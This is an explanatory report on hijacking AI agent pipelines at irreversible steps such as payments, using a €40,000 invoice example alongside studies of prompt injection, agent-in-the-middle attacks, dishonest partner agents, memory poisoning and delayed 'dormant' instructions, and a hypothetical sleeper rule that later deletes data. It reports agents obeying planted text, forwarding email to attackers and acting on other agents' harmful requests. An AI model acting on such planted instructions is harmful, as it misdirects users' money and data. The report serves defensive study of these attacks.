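# Hijacking of AI agent pipelines at high-stakes steps: payments, credential changes and software releases

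## What does it mean to hijack an AI agent pipeline midway?

An AI agent is a language model that can call tools, such as email, a database or a payment system, to carry out a task. An agent pipeline is a workflow in which work passes between agents, ordinary software and people. Hijacking a pipeline midway means interfering after legitimate work has begun and before a step that is hard or impossible to reverse, so that this step benefits the attacker. Everything before the interference can be genuine. For example, a payment can be for a real order and have the right manager's approval, but still go to the attacker's account.

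### Agents, tools and injected instructions

The model inside an agent only produces text, so it acts through software that gives it a list of tools. When the model writes a tool's name and inputs, the software runs the tool and adds the result to the text the model reads next. This repeats until the task ends. An agent with access to a payment system therefore pays someone by writing a short line with an amount and an account number. Agents that spend money are already on the market. Some shop for consumers, and others process suppliers' invoices for businesses and prepare or send the payments.

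An agent receives its developer's instructions in the same stream of text as the emails, files and web pages it opens during a task. *Strengthening AI Agent Hijacking Evaluations*, a technical post from the US government's Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI), identifies this mixing of trusted instructions with untrusted data, an old problem in computer security, as the reason agents are vulnerable. An attacker can write an email that looks like ordinary material for the task but contains an instruction, and the agent may carry it out. Text that an agent reads as data but follows as an instruction is called a prompt injection.

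Researchers test for hijacking by giving an agent a legitimate task and placing an instruction to do something else in the data it will encounter during that task. The attack succeeds if the agent completes the attacker's task. CAISI ran such tests using AgentDojo, a public test suite from ETH Zurich with four simulated settings, one of them a bank.

The harm from a successful hijack depends on which step it reaches. A high-stakes step is hard or impossible to reverse, even if it is easy to carry out. Sending a payment takes one tool call, the same as drafting an email. Someone can fix a bad draft in a minute, but the money from a bad payment may leave the receiving account within the hour. Changing a credential, such as a password or an access key, can lock out the rightful owner and let a stranger act in the owner's name until somebody notices. A software release spreads to customers' machines,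 and withdrawing it from the download page does not remove the copies already installed.

Many pipelines are also multi-party, meaning that their steps belong to different organisations, such as a buyer, a supplier and a payment provider. None of these organisations sees the whole pipeline. For example, the buyer cannot see inside the supplier's mailbox, and the payment provider may never have seen the invoice.

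### An invoice for €40,000

Suppose a supplier has delivered machine parts to a regular customer and wants its money. The honest run goes like this:

1. The supplier's billing agent emails an invoice for €40,000. The invoice carries an order number, a due date and the number of the supplier's bank account.
2. The buyer's accounts-payable agent reads the invoice, finds the purchase order in the buyer's database, confirms that the supplier, the goods and the amount agree, and drafts a payment.
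3. A manager at the buyer reads a summary of the draft and approves it.
4. A payment provider receives the approved order and moves €40,000 to the account named in it. The billing agent sees the money arrive and marks the invoice as paid.

In a hijacked version of the same payment, a criminal replaces the account number somewhere between the supplier's billing system and the payment provider. The accounts-payable agent still finds a matching purchase order, because purchase orders typically record what the buyer ordered and at what price, but not the supplier's bank account. The manager recognises the supplier and the sum, and approves the payment. The provider receives a valid order from a customer it knows and executes it. The first sign of trouble may be the billing agent's reminder that the invoice is overdue.

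This is payee substitution, which means replacing the account that should receive a payment with another one. It may involve prompt injection. For example, the criminal might plant text that leads the agent to overwrite the supplier's stored bank details. But if the criminal only changed the account number on the invoice, the agent followed its instructions correctly using false information. A model that ignored every instruction hidden in its data would have made the same payment. The pipeline could protect the buyer by comparing the invoice's account number with an older one on file and stopping if they differ.

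The €40,000 sum is realistic. In January 2026, the UK's National Crime Agency cited 83 reports of invoice fraud from September 2025, with losses totalling £3,908,086, or just over £47,000 each. Bank data for the whole of 2025 give a lower average for business accounts, about £23,000 a case. At recent exchange rates, €40,000 falls between these two averages.

### How criminals do this to people

This kind of attack predates AI agents. In business email compromise (BEC), a criminal uses or imitates a trusted mailbox to redirect a payment or obtain data. *Increased fraud attempts through BEC* (2026), published in August by Austria's national computer emergency team, CERT.at, describes a family of scenarios that all rely on deception about identity. The criminal may pose as a senior executive who needs an urgent and confidential transfer, a supplier announcing new bank details, or a manager asking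 the personnel department for payroll records.

The variant closest to the €40,000 example is thread hijacking. The criminal gets into a mailbox, perhaps with a stolen password, and reads the messages unnoticed until he finds a conversation about a real invoice. He then waits for the right moment to insert false payment instructions into the thread. The FBI's *Business Email Compromise*, an older explainer, notes that access to genuine billing threads lets criminals time their requests so that accountants do not question them.

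The town of Arlington, Massachusetts, lost $445,945.73 this way, according to a public statement by the town manager that StateScoop reported. The town was rebuilding its high school, and a vendor on the project had emailed staff about problems with processing payments. Criminals were already watching some of the staff's inboxes. According to Government Technology's *How Email Scammers Hit Arlington, Mass., Covered Their Tracks*, they seized on the exchange, diverted four monthly payments meant for the vendor, and used the compromised accounts to hide the fraud. The vendor's genuine complaint gave them a plausible opening that would have been hard to invent.

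Larger groups use the same method. *25 Defendants Convicted in International $215M Scam That Targeted 1,000+ Victims* (2026), from the U.S. Attorney's Office, Northern District of Ohio, describes a scheme that took about $215 million from victims in 47 states and 19 countries. Its members monitored hacked accounts to learn each victim's business practices and contacts before requesting payment from the account's owner or someone corresponding with the owner. One business sent $2.7 million to a shell company. *Transnational Email Fraud Scheme Nets Prison Terms for Four Defendants*, from the U.S. Attorney's Office, Southern District of Florida, describes another group, which stole more than $38 million. It watched email about legitimate transactions and then impersonated the business partner who was due to receive the money. The leader of its American operation was sentenced to 17 years in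 prison.

Some criminals fabricate an email thread instead of breaking into a real one. Microsoft (2026) reported a campaign of more than a million emails that impersonated chief executives and asked accounts-payable departments for a payment of nearly $50,000. Each email included a fake invoice and a fake thread between the executive and a well-known software company, and the templates showed signs of generative AI. Fake threads are easy to produce in bulk, but a buyer who matches invoices to purchase orders has a good chance of catching them because no order exists. This check does not help against a hijacked thread, which concerns a real order.

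### What the loss figures count

The *2025 IC3 Annual Report* (2026), from the FBI's Internet Crime Complaint Center, records 24,768 complaints of business email compromise and $3,046,598,558 in losses, or roughly $123,000 a complaint. Only investment fraud cost victims more. The category is much wider than thread hijacking, since it covers unauthorised transfers that criminals obtain by compromising email accounts, phone numbers or virtual meeting applications, whether or not anyone was expecting to pay an invoice. The figures omit victims who never report. Some victims file twice, though the FBI removes duplicate losses as far as it can.

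UK Finance, the trade body for British banks and payment firms, publishes figures closer to the running example. Its category of invoice and mandate scams covers cases in which a victim tries to pay a legitimate payee but a criminal persuades them to send the money elsewhere. UK Finance's *Annual Fraud Report 2026* (2026) lists losses of £41.3 million across 2,305 cases in 2025, including £28 million on business accounts. Member firms report the data, and each affected account counts as one case. The figures include money that banks later recovered and exclude failed attempts. The report lists fraud by criminals posing as chief executives separately, at £5.6 million.

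The two totals are therefore a poor basis for comparing the countries, especially since they use different definitions. The British figures can be compared over time. Losses from invoice and mandate scams have fallen by 40% since 2020, to the lowest level on record. UK Finance credits investment in prevention and customer education. As a trade body, it has an interest in that explanation, but the fall itself is large and nearly continuous.

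In the same data, victims of invoice and mandate scams got back 48% of their money in 2025, which gives a rough idea of how reversible a payment is. Personal account holders recovered about 71%, while businesses recovered 38% (£10.6 million of the £28 million they lost). Britain's mandatory reimbursement rules cover individuals, charities and very small firms, so they would probably not cover a company large enough to run the pipeline in the example.

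Neither body counts hijacked agents. The FBI labels complaints that mention artificial intelligence as "AI related", and in 2025 this label covered 22,364 complaints and $893 million in losses. But the label doesn't distinguish cases where a criminal used AI to write the email from cases where the victim's AI read it. The official figures show that redirecting payments is lucrative when people read the emails, but not how much of that income criminals would keep if agents read them instead.

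### What changes when an agent reads the thread

CERT.at stresses that the fraud takes little technical effort and relies mainly on a credible story and a rough understanding of how companies approve payments. Both also work on an agent that gets its information about the transaction from the thread. Like a clerk, the agent sees the right supplier, project and amount, with new bank details.

The warning signs carry over less well. CERT.at tells staff to look out for false urgency, demands for secrecy, a sender who cannot take phone calls, an almost correct address, and sudden changes to a known supplier's bank details. Most of these are absent in the €40,000 example. The criminal doesn't need to create urgency because the payment is due anyway, and if the message comes from the supplier's own mailbox, the address is correct too. The only sign left is the changed account number, which the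 person or system handling the invoice has to notice without any clues from the message's tone.

Prompt injection also exploits an agent's tendency to sometimes mistake text it is processing, such as a sentence in an invoice, for an order from the people it works for. Human clerks don't make this mistake, although a criminal can deceive them about where the money should go.

Speed matters because people discover many frauds by accident, when a supplier calls about something else or a colleague remembers that the old account was at a different bank. A clerk who pays invoices in a weekly batch leaves several days for that to happen. An agent can draft the payment seconds after the invoice arrives, and if approval is quick, the money may be gone the same morning.

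Volume helps the attacker in two ways. One accounts-payable agent may handle every invoice a company receives, so a message that fools it once will probably fool it again. The attacker can also easily repeat failed attempts, and a language model's output varies from one run to the next. When CAISI tried each of five attacks 25 times instead of once, the average success rate rose from 57% to 80%. The agent in those tests ran on a version of Anthropic's Claude from October 2024, which newer models have long since replaced, so the percentages are out of date. The reason for the increase still applies as long as a failed attempt takes little effort and alerts nobody. Volume could also favour the defender, because a tired clerk skips checks, whereas software can compare the account number on every invoice with the one on file if someone has built that check in.

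The last difference is who checks the decisive step. CERT.at recommends that no one person should both approve and execute a transfer. The example formally complies, since the manager approves the payment and the payment provider executes it. But the manager reads a summary written by an agent, which may omit the account number or show one that the manager has no reason to know by heart. The provider's software correctly establishes that the order is valid and comes from its customer. Both have passed the payment, yet no person has compared the account number with anything. CERT.at and the National Crime Agency both advise finance staff to ring the supplier on a number they already hold before paying into a changed account. A clerk may make that call on a hunch, but a pipeline includes it only if somebody has added it as a step.

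## Who can interfere with a pipeline, and why would they wait?

Security researchers use a threat model to describe what an attacker controls, knows and wants. An attack's success rate means little without one. An attack that works nine times in ten is much more alarming if anyone with an email address can try it than if it requires administrator access to the buyer's servers.

### What the attacker controls, knows and wants

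*What Guides the Agent?* (2026) starts from assumptions common in work on prompt injection. It treats the user as trustworthy and outside sources of text, such as databases and other companies' services, as untrustworthy. It treats the agent as "honest but vulnerable", meaning that the agent does not set out to harm its user but may mistake outside text for an instruction.

*Beyond Single-Model Injection* (Paul and Nandy, 2026) applies similar assumptions to a pipeline of several agents. The attacker controls content that at least one agent processes but does not control any of the agents. The attacker wants an agent to act outside its role, for instance by leaking data, skipping a compliance check or passing corrupted output to the next agent. The criminal in the €40,000 invoice example has a narrower aim. He wants the money in his own account, and he wants nobody to look for it until he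 has moved it.

Researchers make different assumptions about what the attacker knows. *Red-Teaming LLM Multi-Agent Systems via Communication Attacks* (He, Lin and colleagues, 2025) assumes that the attacker knows the task but not how the agents are connected or which models they run on. *MESA* (Li, Domico and colleagues, 2026) assumes that the attacker knows the layout, the agents' roles and the kinds of task, so that the system's security does not depend on keeping them secret. A thread hijacker falls somewhere in between, knowing the supplier, the sum and the due date, but probably not what software the buyer uses.

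### Five positions along the €40,000 payment

An outside sender has the weakest position. Anyone can email the accounts-payable address, but an invented invoice would fail the purchase-order check, so the sender needs prompt injection. Most attempts may fail, but each one costs almost nothing to send.

A criminal with access to the supplier's mailbox does not need injection, because he can put his own account number on a real invoice. But he can act only through email, so he cannot edit the buyer's records himself. He also loses his access if the supplier changes the password.

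A dishonest partner agent belongs to another organisation and is authorised to take part in the pipeline. It might be the supplier's billing agent, or an outside service that the buyer's agent consults about approvals. *We Have All the Cards* (2026) distinguishes a provider that was malicious from the start from a legitimate one that an attacker later took over. Both can publish a misleading agent card, the file an agent uses to advertise its identity and skills. Setting up a malicious provider takes little more than registering a web domain. Vetting new partners should catch some malicious providers, but it does little against an attacker who takes over an established partner.

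Partner agents increasingly communicate through shared standards such as Agent2Agent (A2A), which Google introduced in 2025 and the Linux Foundation now governs. *A2ABreak* (Lotfi, Rahman and colleagues, 2026) analysed the A2A specification and found 11 weaknesses that an attacker could exploit without breaking any of its rules. By design, an agent that delegates a task cannot see how the remote agent carries it out. The skills listed on an agent card are also the provider's own claims, and A2A has no mechanism for verifying them.

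*Agent-Canary-Mas* (Liu, Gai and colleagues, 2026) measures what a dishonest participant with valid credentials can achieve. In one of its finance scenarios, a coordinating agent must find out whether a batch of payments has been approved. A dishonest service describes itself misleadingly so that the coordinator will ask it instead of the proper source. The payment agent may then accept the false answer, or check other evidence and hold the batch.

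The researchers built 975 pairs of tasks, with the two tasks in each pair identical except for one such deviation, and ran them with three recent models, including OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Terra. The immediate trick, such as getting the coordinator to choose the wrong service, often worked in 90% or more of runs. Between 7.1% and 100% of those successes changed the outcome, depending on the type of attack, the protocol and the model. In finance tasks run with the model MiniMax-M3, the trick worked 86.1% of the time on average, and 65.5% of those successes changed the outcome. Buyers can take some reassurance from the roughly one-third that did not. However, the tasks were simulations, and a language model judged the less clear-cut outcomes.

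In the fourth position, the attacker tampers with a tool or record that the agent consults, such as the supplier's entry in the buyer's database. This requires write access, but not necessarily a break-in. Some companies let suppliers update their own details through a web portal, so a stolen supplier password could be enough.

Controlling an agent inside the pipeline is the strongest position for an attacker and usually the hardest to obtain. A criminal who controls the accounts-payable agent doesn't need to deceive it. He can put one account number in the payment order and another in the summary the manager reads. The attacker in He and colleagues' work has nearly as much power without controlling the agent, because he can read and alter every message that reaches it.

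A criminal can also move between positions. An outside sender starts in a weak position, but if his injected text changes a stored bank account, the tampered record will keep working after somebody deletes his email.

### A different action, a wrong value or a false fact

Interference can make an agent take a different action, such as sending a second payment that nobody requested. It can also change a value within the intended action, so that the agent pays the right invoice but sends the money to the wrong account. Or it can give the agent false information, such as a record that goods have passed inspection, which leads it to release a payment it should have held, even if its reasoning is otherwise sound.

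*The Landscape of Prompt Injection Threats in LLM Agents* (Wang, Li and colleagues, 2026) introduces a test suite called AgentPI. Its attack types include switching the tool an agent uses, altering a value such as an account number, and fabricating facts to send the agent down the wrong branch of an if-then rule. *Blocking at the Boundary* (2026) uses the term parameter tampering for a permitted action whose target, value or content an attacker has influenced. This description fits a payment in which an attacker has used the agent to substitute the payee.

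When a workflow runs with a wrong value, nearly everything a reviewer would examine is still normal. The log shows the usual tools in the usual order, and the ledger records a settled invoice. An unrequested payment would add a line to the log, and a false inspection report might contradict the warehouse's records. A substituted account number contradicts only other copies of the account number, which the buyer may not have or may not check.

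Wang and colleagues tested eight defences on AgentPI. Two of them, Progent and Melon, stopped almost all attacks that switched the agent's action, but neither helped significantly when the attack altered a value or a fact. The agent ran on GPT-4o-mini, a small model from 2024, so the success rates are weak evidence about current systems. The reason these defences miss altered values and facts doesn't depend on the model, though. They check whether the agent is allowed to use a tool, so they let the accounts-payable agent make a payment without checking whether the account number is right.

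Forbidding agents to use values from outside text would stop the attack, but it would also prevent much of their work. *ARGUS* (2026) points out that in many requests, decisions such as which bill to pay depend on what the agent finds while working. An instruction to pay this month's invoices contains no account numbers, so the agent has to find them elsewhere. Wang and colleagues judged that 34 of the 41 defences they surveyed could not support tasks of this kind.

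The three effects can also follow one another. Suppose a criminal sends a false message that a supplier has changed banks, and an agent updates the supplier's record. Next month, a different agent reads that record and pays a genuine invoice into the criminal's account. The text this second agent reads may contain no sign of an attack.

### How trust passes between agents

The agent that makes a payment may never see the email that led to it. It receives another agent's report, where the new account number looks like an ordinary result of the buyer's own process. The report may not mention that the number came from an unverified email.

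Computer security has long called this the confused deputy problem, in which someone without authority tricks a program into misusing its own legitimate authority. Triedman, Jha and Shmatikov (2025) showed how it arises among language-model agents in *Multi-Agent Systems Execute Arbitrary Malicious Code*, which is one origin of the current work on multi-agent hijacking. They assumed that all the agents were honest. One agent read hostile content and included the attacker's request in its own report, and the coordinating agent acted on the request.

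Triedman and colleagues tried this on three open-source multi-agent frameworks. Hostile web pages caused the systems to run malicious code in 45% to 64% of attempts, averaged across models, while older prompt-injection methods almost never worked. In some runs, one agent refused to take a harmful action, but the system still carried it out another way.

He et al. introduced the agent-in-the-middle attack in the same year. Their attacker altered only the messages going to one agent and relied on that agent to mislead the others. The attack succeeded in more than 40% of cases in every setting and in more than 70% in most settings. The tasks were exam questions and small programming problems. An attack also counted as successful if it made the system refuse to help, which is easier than making it redirect money.

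*The Dark Side of LLMs* (Lupinacci, Pironti and colleagues, 2025) tested 18 models and found that every one would carry out a harmful request from another agent. Some had refused the same request when it reached them by other routes, so their safety training did not fully carry over to requests from other agents.

All three studies used models that have since been replaced, so their exact rates are out of date. But Liu and colleagues' results with GPT-5.6 Terra suggest that misplaced trust is still a problem. In their A2A tests of mistaken identity, the trick worked in 98.0% of runs, and 84.9% of those successes changed the outcome.

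Honest mistakes pass through a pipeline in the same way. *Security Considerations for Multi-agent Systems* (Nguyen, Ndebugre and Arremsetty, 2026) describes how one agent can extract the wrong customer number from a conversation, leading the next agent to look up the wrong person's account. The second agent assumes that the first has done its job, and a criminal who alters an invoice relies on agents making the same assumption.

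Proving the sender's identity solves only part of the problem. According to Lotfi and colleagues, agents using A2A verify identity one step at a time. A payment provider's agent can confirm that the buyer's agent sent an order, but not who or what prompted the buyer's agent to send it. Under Liu and colleagues' condition, an agent may rely on a message for an action only if the message is valid and its sender has authority over that action. A signature can show that a message came from the supplier's billing agent, but the buyer has to decide in advance whether that agent may change the supplier's bank details.

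### Where a false message does the most harm

Paul and Nandy measured how often injected text gets through at different points in a pipeline. Their system had six agents that retrieved and analysed company filings, checked the results against regulations and wrote the output. They defined 14 attack routes and tried 50 malicious texts on each, revising texts that failed in early rounds.

Attacks through tool output, such as retrieved documents, succeeded in 43% of attempts, compared with 31% for attacks through messages between agents, 28% for those that manipulated the coordinating agent, and 19% for those through the user's own input. The average over all 14 routes was 31.2%. Four of the six agents were vulnerable to at least one attack, even though they had standing instructions to reject unauthorised requests.

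These figures are probably high for current systems, because Paul and Nandy ran every attack on three 2024 models (GPT-4o, Claude 3.5 Sonnet and Llama 3 70B) and reported the worst result. But the figures may understate the danger to payments. Paul and Nandy counted an attack as successful when an agent acted outside its permitted scope, and an accounts-payable agent that pays the wrong account is still doing something it has permission to do.

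Li and colleagues came closer to the problem of a wrong value. They studied how much harm an attacker causes by corrupting each communication channel in a system, meaning each one-way link from one agent to another. They ran a task normally, then ran it again while intercepting one channel and replacing its messages with plausible but false information. The other agents worked as usual and could ignore the falsehood, correct it or pass it on. The attack succeeded if the task came out right in the normal run but wrong in the second.

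Their most relevant scenario is a customer-service department that decides on refunds, exchanges and repairs. Five agents split the information and the work: one talks to the customer, one reads the database, one has the policy, one handles transactions and one supervises. When the agents worked in a chain, each passing its results to the next, corrupting a channel changed the decision about 35% of the time on average. When every agent could talk to every other, this fell to about 10%. Successful attacks were concentrated in a few channels, with the top 20% accounting for 59% of them.

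Attack success depended on what the agents knew as well as how they were connected. In a separate test, identical agents debated a question that all of them had seen, and attacks succeeded on average no more than about 7% of the time, since an agent with its own copy of the facts can spot a false message. In the invoice pipeline, the purchase order provides an independent copy of the goods and the price, so a false price would probably stand out. But if the agent looks for the account number only on the invoice, it has nothing to check that number against.

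The 35% figure assumes an attacker who can corrupt any channel, and few attackers can. Li and colleagues therefore sorted channels by what an attacker would need to reach them. Corrupting messages from the supervisor or the transaction agent often did the most damage, with success rates of around 70% in one layout, but an attacker would have to intercept internal traffic or take over an agent. Success rates were 5% to 18% for channels that an outsider could influence by writing to the customer-facing agent or editing records a customer controls. False database reports did more damage than false customer messages because the other agents accepted what the database reported as fact but were somewhat sceptical of the customer. When an attacker could use only one channel within reach, the success rate in the chain layout dropped to about 5%.

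MESA mainly aims to rank channels before any attack happens, using the system's layout and the effect of removing or blanking each channel during normal work. Checking the top-ranked 20% of channels with an automated detector prevented 32.2% of successful attacks, compared with 14.0% for a random 20%. Checking every channel prevented only 34.0%, so most attacks got past the detector wherever Li and colleagues placed it. The ranking is also useful to attackers. In the sparser layouts, an attacker who knew which two channels were protected could defeat a fixed arrangement of protection almost completely by choosing other channels.

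These results come from simulations with fairly small open models (up to 27 billion parameters), and the customer-service set contained only 20 tasks. The percentages would differ in a real accounts department, but the pattern is more likely to carry over because it depends on whether a later agent can independently check the information it receives.

### What waiting gains and what it costs

A criminal can keep watch himself, as thread hijackers do when they monitor a mailbox until a payment falls due. He can also plant something and leave it there, such as a changed record or a dormant instruction (an injected instruction that has no effect until a later event or step).

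One reason to wait is that checks happen at particular moments. After a manager approves an action, only the remaining checks can catch interference, though developers can build a pipeline to reject changes made after approval.

Trust also grows with time. *ChainWatch* (2026) divides attacks on tool-using agents into six stages and places "trust building" before the injection. During this stage the attacker's activity looks ordinary and touches nothing sensitive, which gives monitoring software a clean record to compare later activity against. A partner agent that has sent ten honest invoices has a similar record with the buyer. The stages come from attacks described in the research literature, so they do not show how often criminals build trust first.

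Waiting also leaves the victim less time to react. If a false account number takes effect in March and the payment is due in June, somebody has three months to notice it, but if it takes effect minutes before the transfer, the money may be gone before anyone looks. An instruction that acts too early may also be wasted on an agent that can read invoices but not pay them.

However, planted text has to survive until the right moment, and the agent may never read it. In one test in *Depth-Dependent Indirect Prompt Injection in Tool-Calling ReAct Agents* (2026), researchers moved an injected instruction from the first tool an agent would use to the second. The agent found its answer with the first tool and stopped, so it never encountered the instruction. In another task, which required both steps, the agent reached the planted text and obeyed it.

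Text that an agent reads can still be lost at the next handover. Agents often pass on summaries, which would probably leave out a sentence that has nothing to do with the invoice. Somebody may also delete the email, correct the record or notice something odd. If an instruction had an 80% chance of surviving each of five handovers, and the chances were independent, it would reach the end about a third of the time (0.8⁵ ≈ 0.33). The 80% is only an illustration, and experiments are needed to tell whether real agents preserve planted instructions.

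An attacker who plants a false account number risks less by waiting than one who plants dormant instructions. Nobody can pay the invoice without an account number, so every summary that leads to a payment has to keep it. A false entry in the supplier database can also last for months unless the supplier or an employee checks it. The criminal with access to the mailbox doesn't depend on an agent's memory, because he can write his message on the day he needs it, but he risks discovery for as long as he stays. Dormant instructions therefore look most useful to an attacker who can get text into the pipeline early and cannot come back later.

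Multi-step attacks have become more common among published cases. *The Promptware Kill Chain* (2026) finds that known incidents grew from two or three stages in 2023 to as many as five, and that some leave instructions that persist across sessions. The collection includes researchers' demonstrations, so it is better evidence of what attackers could do than of what criminals have done.

*Compositional Threat Analysis of Latent Compromise in LLM Agent Systems* (Matsuoka, 2026) describes an extreme hypothetical case of waiting, named "Order 66" after the command in *Star Wars* that turns a trusted army against the people it serves. Many organisations install the same agent add-on or share the same stored memory, which contains a hidden destructive rule. The agents behave normally for months. Then a routine-looking email activates the rule, and every agent with enough authority starts deleting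 data, including any backups it can reach.

The scenario is difficult to defend against partly because one person could plant the rule and another could activate it much later. Deleting the email would leave the rule in place, and restoring a system from a contaminated copy could bring the rule back after it had been removed. The attack would also travel through the channels that organisations trust for updates and messages. The damage would still depend on each agent's permissions. An agent that could only draft text, for example, could not delete anything.

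Researchers have demonstrated the separate parts of this scenario, but Matsuoka found no public record of the whole sequence in the evidence he reviewed up to 5 August 2026. He also warns against treating separate laboratory results as one observed attack, because steps that succeeded in different experiments may not work together.

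## Can a planted instruction lie dormant until a later step?

In experiments, models that ignored a planted command when they first read it have carried it out later, in some cases after the software had wiped the original conversation. The measured rates range from 0% to 100%. Splitting the attack into the separate events it depends on makes much of that variation easier to understand.

### Read, survive, act

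A dormant instruction works only if three things happen. First, an agent has to read it. Then the instruction has to persist until the decisive step, whether in the agent's context (the text the model is currently processing), in a memory that the agent keeps between sessions, or in a file or record that an agent will open later. Finally, an agent has to act on it at that step.

The chance of overall success is the product of three probabilities, each conditional on the events before it:

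P(success) = P(read) × P(survive, given read) × P(act, given read and survived)

Suppose a criminal emails the buyer in March, hoping to redirect a payment due in June. As invented figures, let the agent read 60% of such emails, have half of the instructions it reads still available to it in June, and obey 40% of those. The attack then succeeds 12% of the time (0.6 × 0.5 × 0.4 = 0.12). A defence that halves any one of these figures cuts the success rate to 6%, and one that reduces any of them to zero stops the attack. Repetition helps the attacker here too, since at least one of twenty independent attempts at 12% each would succeed about 92% of the time.

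The formula holds only if the rates come from the same set of cases, because the instructions most likely to survive may also be the ones an agent is most likely to obey. It also covers only one route. If the planted text is both in the agent's memory and in a document the agent can search, a defence that blocks the memory route doesn't stop the agent from finding the text in the document.

Most of the experiments below give the agent a task that requires it to open the planted text, so it is almost certain to read the instruction. They therefore mainly provide evidence about whether the instruction survives until a later step and whether the agent then acts on it.

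### The same goal, now or later

*Defusing Explosive Prompts* (Szczepaniak, Feldman and colleagues, 2026) used 896 matched pairs of injected instructions to isolate the effect of delay. The instructions in each pair had the same malicious goal and sat in the same document and simulated environment, but one told the agent to act at once and the other told it to act only when a certain condition was met later.

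Each test had two turns. The agent first did a harmless task that involved opening the document, then received a second harmless message from the user, which met the condition. Both versions ran for both turns, so the delayed instruction had no extra turn in which to work. An attack counted as successful only if the agent made the tool call its goal required and the call ran. The environments came from AgentDojo, so the money and emails were simulated.

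The first research question was whether delay makes a model more likely to carry out the goal. It did on all seven models:

| Model | Immediate instruction | Delayed instruction | Share of delayed successes that were truly dormant |
|---|---|---|---|
| Grok-4.20 | 0.0% | 34.2% | 99% |
| Llama-3.1-70B | 0.1% | 26.1% | about 100% |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash | 3.0% | 19.4% | 87% |
| Llama-3.1-8B | 13.4% | 18.6% | 45% |
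| GPT-4.1 | 0.0% | 13.1% | 98% |
| Qwen2.5-72B | 0.0% | 2.1% | nearly all |
| Qwen2.5-32B | 0.0% | 2.1% | nearly all |
| Average | 2.4% | 16.5% | |

The last column matters because an agent might ignore the condition and act immediately, which would be an ordinary injection. Szczepaniak and colleagues counted an instruction as dormant only if the agent did nothing malicious on the first turn and then acted on the second. By that standard, the planted instructions lay dormant on every model except the small Llama, which often acted on the first turn. Instructions meant to take effect immediately never did so on the second turn.

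The researchers conclude that delay helps an attacker most against models that refuse immediate commands. They suggest this is because a delayed instruction seems to add to the user's request, whereas an immediate one overrides it. The two Qwen models don't fit this explanation well. They also refused every immediate command but carried out only about one in fifty delayed instructions, and they often identified the planted text as phishing. A model's resistance to immediate injection is therefore a poor predictor of its resistance to delayed injection.

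Success also depended on the kind of condition, ranging from about 2% to about 60% on Grok-4.20. The 16.5% average therefore reflects the researchers' mix of conditions, and the rate in a real workflow could be much higher or lower.

Grok-4.20 carried out instructions from all nine categories of malicious goal, including 36% of those for financial fraud. Llama-3.1-70B carried out instructions from seven categories, including 42% of those for fraud. The Qwen models followed few of the malicious instructions, and nearly all of those involved one goal in a simulated workplace chat.

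Training against injection helped only partly. Meta-SecAlign-70B, a version of Llama trained to ignore instructions in outside data, carried out none of the immediate instructions but 11.8% of the delayed ones, always on the second turn. According to Szczepaniak and colleagues, the planted text had by then become part of the conversation history, which the model treats as more trustworthy than newly retrieved data.

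The team also tested nine commercial agents, mostly coding assistants, running 30 trials of each version per product. Delayed instructions succeeded in 43% to 83% of trials, depending on the product, compared with at most 3% for immediate ones. With so few trials, the true rate for the product at 43% could plausibly be anywhere from 27% to 61%. Many of the products also ran on small, cheap models.

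### Catching the instruction on arrival

A classifier can stop a delayed instruction by scoring each outside text and blocking suspicious ones before the agent reads them. Szczepaniak and colleagues tested three existing classifiers, setting each to wrongly flag about 1% of harmless texts. On a fixed collection of documents, Prompt Guard 2 caught 52.7% of the delayed instructions, PIGuard 40.5% and PIShield 13.4%.

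The classifiers ranked differently when the researchers applied them to text that agents had encountered during tasks. Without a defence, delayed attacks on the agent in this test succeeded 34.3% of the time. PIShield, the weakest on the documents, cut this to 9.7%, Prompt Guard 2 to 22.7% and PIGuard only to 31.7%. The documents were mostly short and conversational, while the agents' tools returned longer, machine-formatted text. A buyer choosing a classifier would therefore learn more from testing it on their own invoices and database output than from a published detection score.

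None of the three detectors had seen delayed instructions in training. Retraining on them reduced attack success to 7.5% with Prompt Guard 2 and 8.1% with PIGuard. So the original weakness came largely from missing training examples, not from any inherent difficulty in detecting delayed instructions.

The researchers' own classifier, DeFuse, takes about a millisecond per document. It reduced attack success to 3.0% at a setting that wrongly flags 5% of harmless texts. When that rate was lowered to 0.1%, attacks succeeded 25.8% of the time.

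DeFuse raises more false alarms on long documents, such as contracts, than on one-page invoices because it scores many short, overlapping passages and flags the document if any one of them looks suspicious. If each harmless passage has an independent 1% chance of a false alarm, a document with N passages has a 1 − 0.99ᴺ chance of being flagged, or about 98% for 400 passages. With a threshold chosen on ordinary emails, DeFuse flagged 84% of a set of long government reports.

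DeFuse also did worse on unfamiliar attacks. It caught 88% of test instructions built entirely from components it had not seen, with a false-positive rate of 4.7%. The researchers did not test it against an attacker who rewrites an instruction to get past it.

### Storing an instruction without acting on it

Leong (2026), in *Injection-Execution Dissociation*, tested a longer delay than two turns of one conversation. The test had four sessions, each a new conversation, and only the agent's memory and the company's documents carried over between them. In the first session, the user asked the agent to look up company rules and save them to its memory. One of the documents it found contained an instruction to send copies of emails to an attacker. The next two sessions contained unrelated work. In the fourth, the user asked for a draft of a project update.

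Leong recorded separately whether the attacker's address was in memory after the first session and whether the agent later sent anything to it. He tested 29 model versions from OpenAI, Google and Anthropic, most of them ten times. Seven sent data to the attacker in at least nine runs out of ten, and another eleven did so in some runs.

The other eleven models never sent anything, but for different reasons. GPT-5.6 Terra, GPT-5.6 Luna and Gemini 3.7 Flash usually saved something, but never the attacker's address. Claude Opus 4.5 saved nothing and mostly explained that it was declining. Three other Claude models sometimes saved the address, but only as part of a security warning. With Claude Opus 5, a content filter ended the session before the model either complied or declined.

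Whether GPT-5.4 acted on a stored malicious instruction depended on the task. In Leong's earlier test, it saved the instruction in all 40 runs and sent nothing in any of them, but the user had asked only for a draft and had supplied no news to put in it, so the task gave little reason to send an email. In a follow-up, the user supplied the news and asked the agent to send the message, and GPT-5.4 copied in the attacker in all 20 runs. GPT-5.6 Sol and Claude Haiku 4.5, which had also sent the attacker nothing in the earlier test, copied in the attacker in 5 and 6 of 20 runs, respectively.

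The follow-up changed both the news and the request to send, so it cannot separate their effects. It still shows that a payment pipeline test that stops at a draft payment may find no attack only because the agent never reached the step where the instruction would apply.

Whether the agent contacted the attacker also depended on what it had saved in its memory. In the follow-up runs with GPT-5.6 Sol and Claude Haiku 4.5, it did so in 11 of the 17 runs where it had saved a plain instruction, and in none of the 23 where it had saved a warning, a note to verify the rule first, or nothing about the address.

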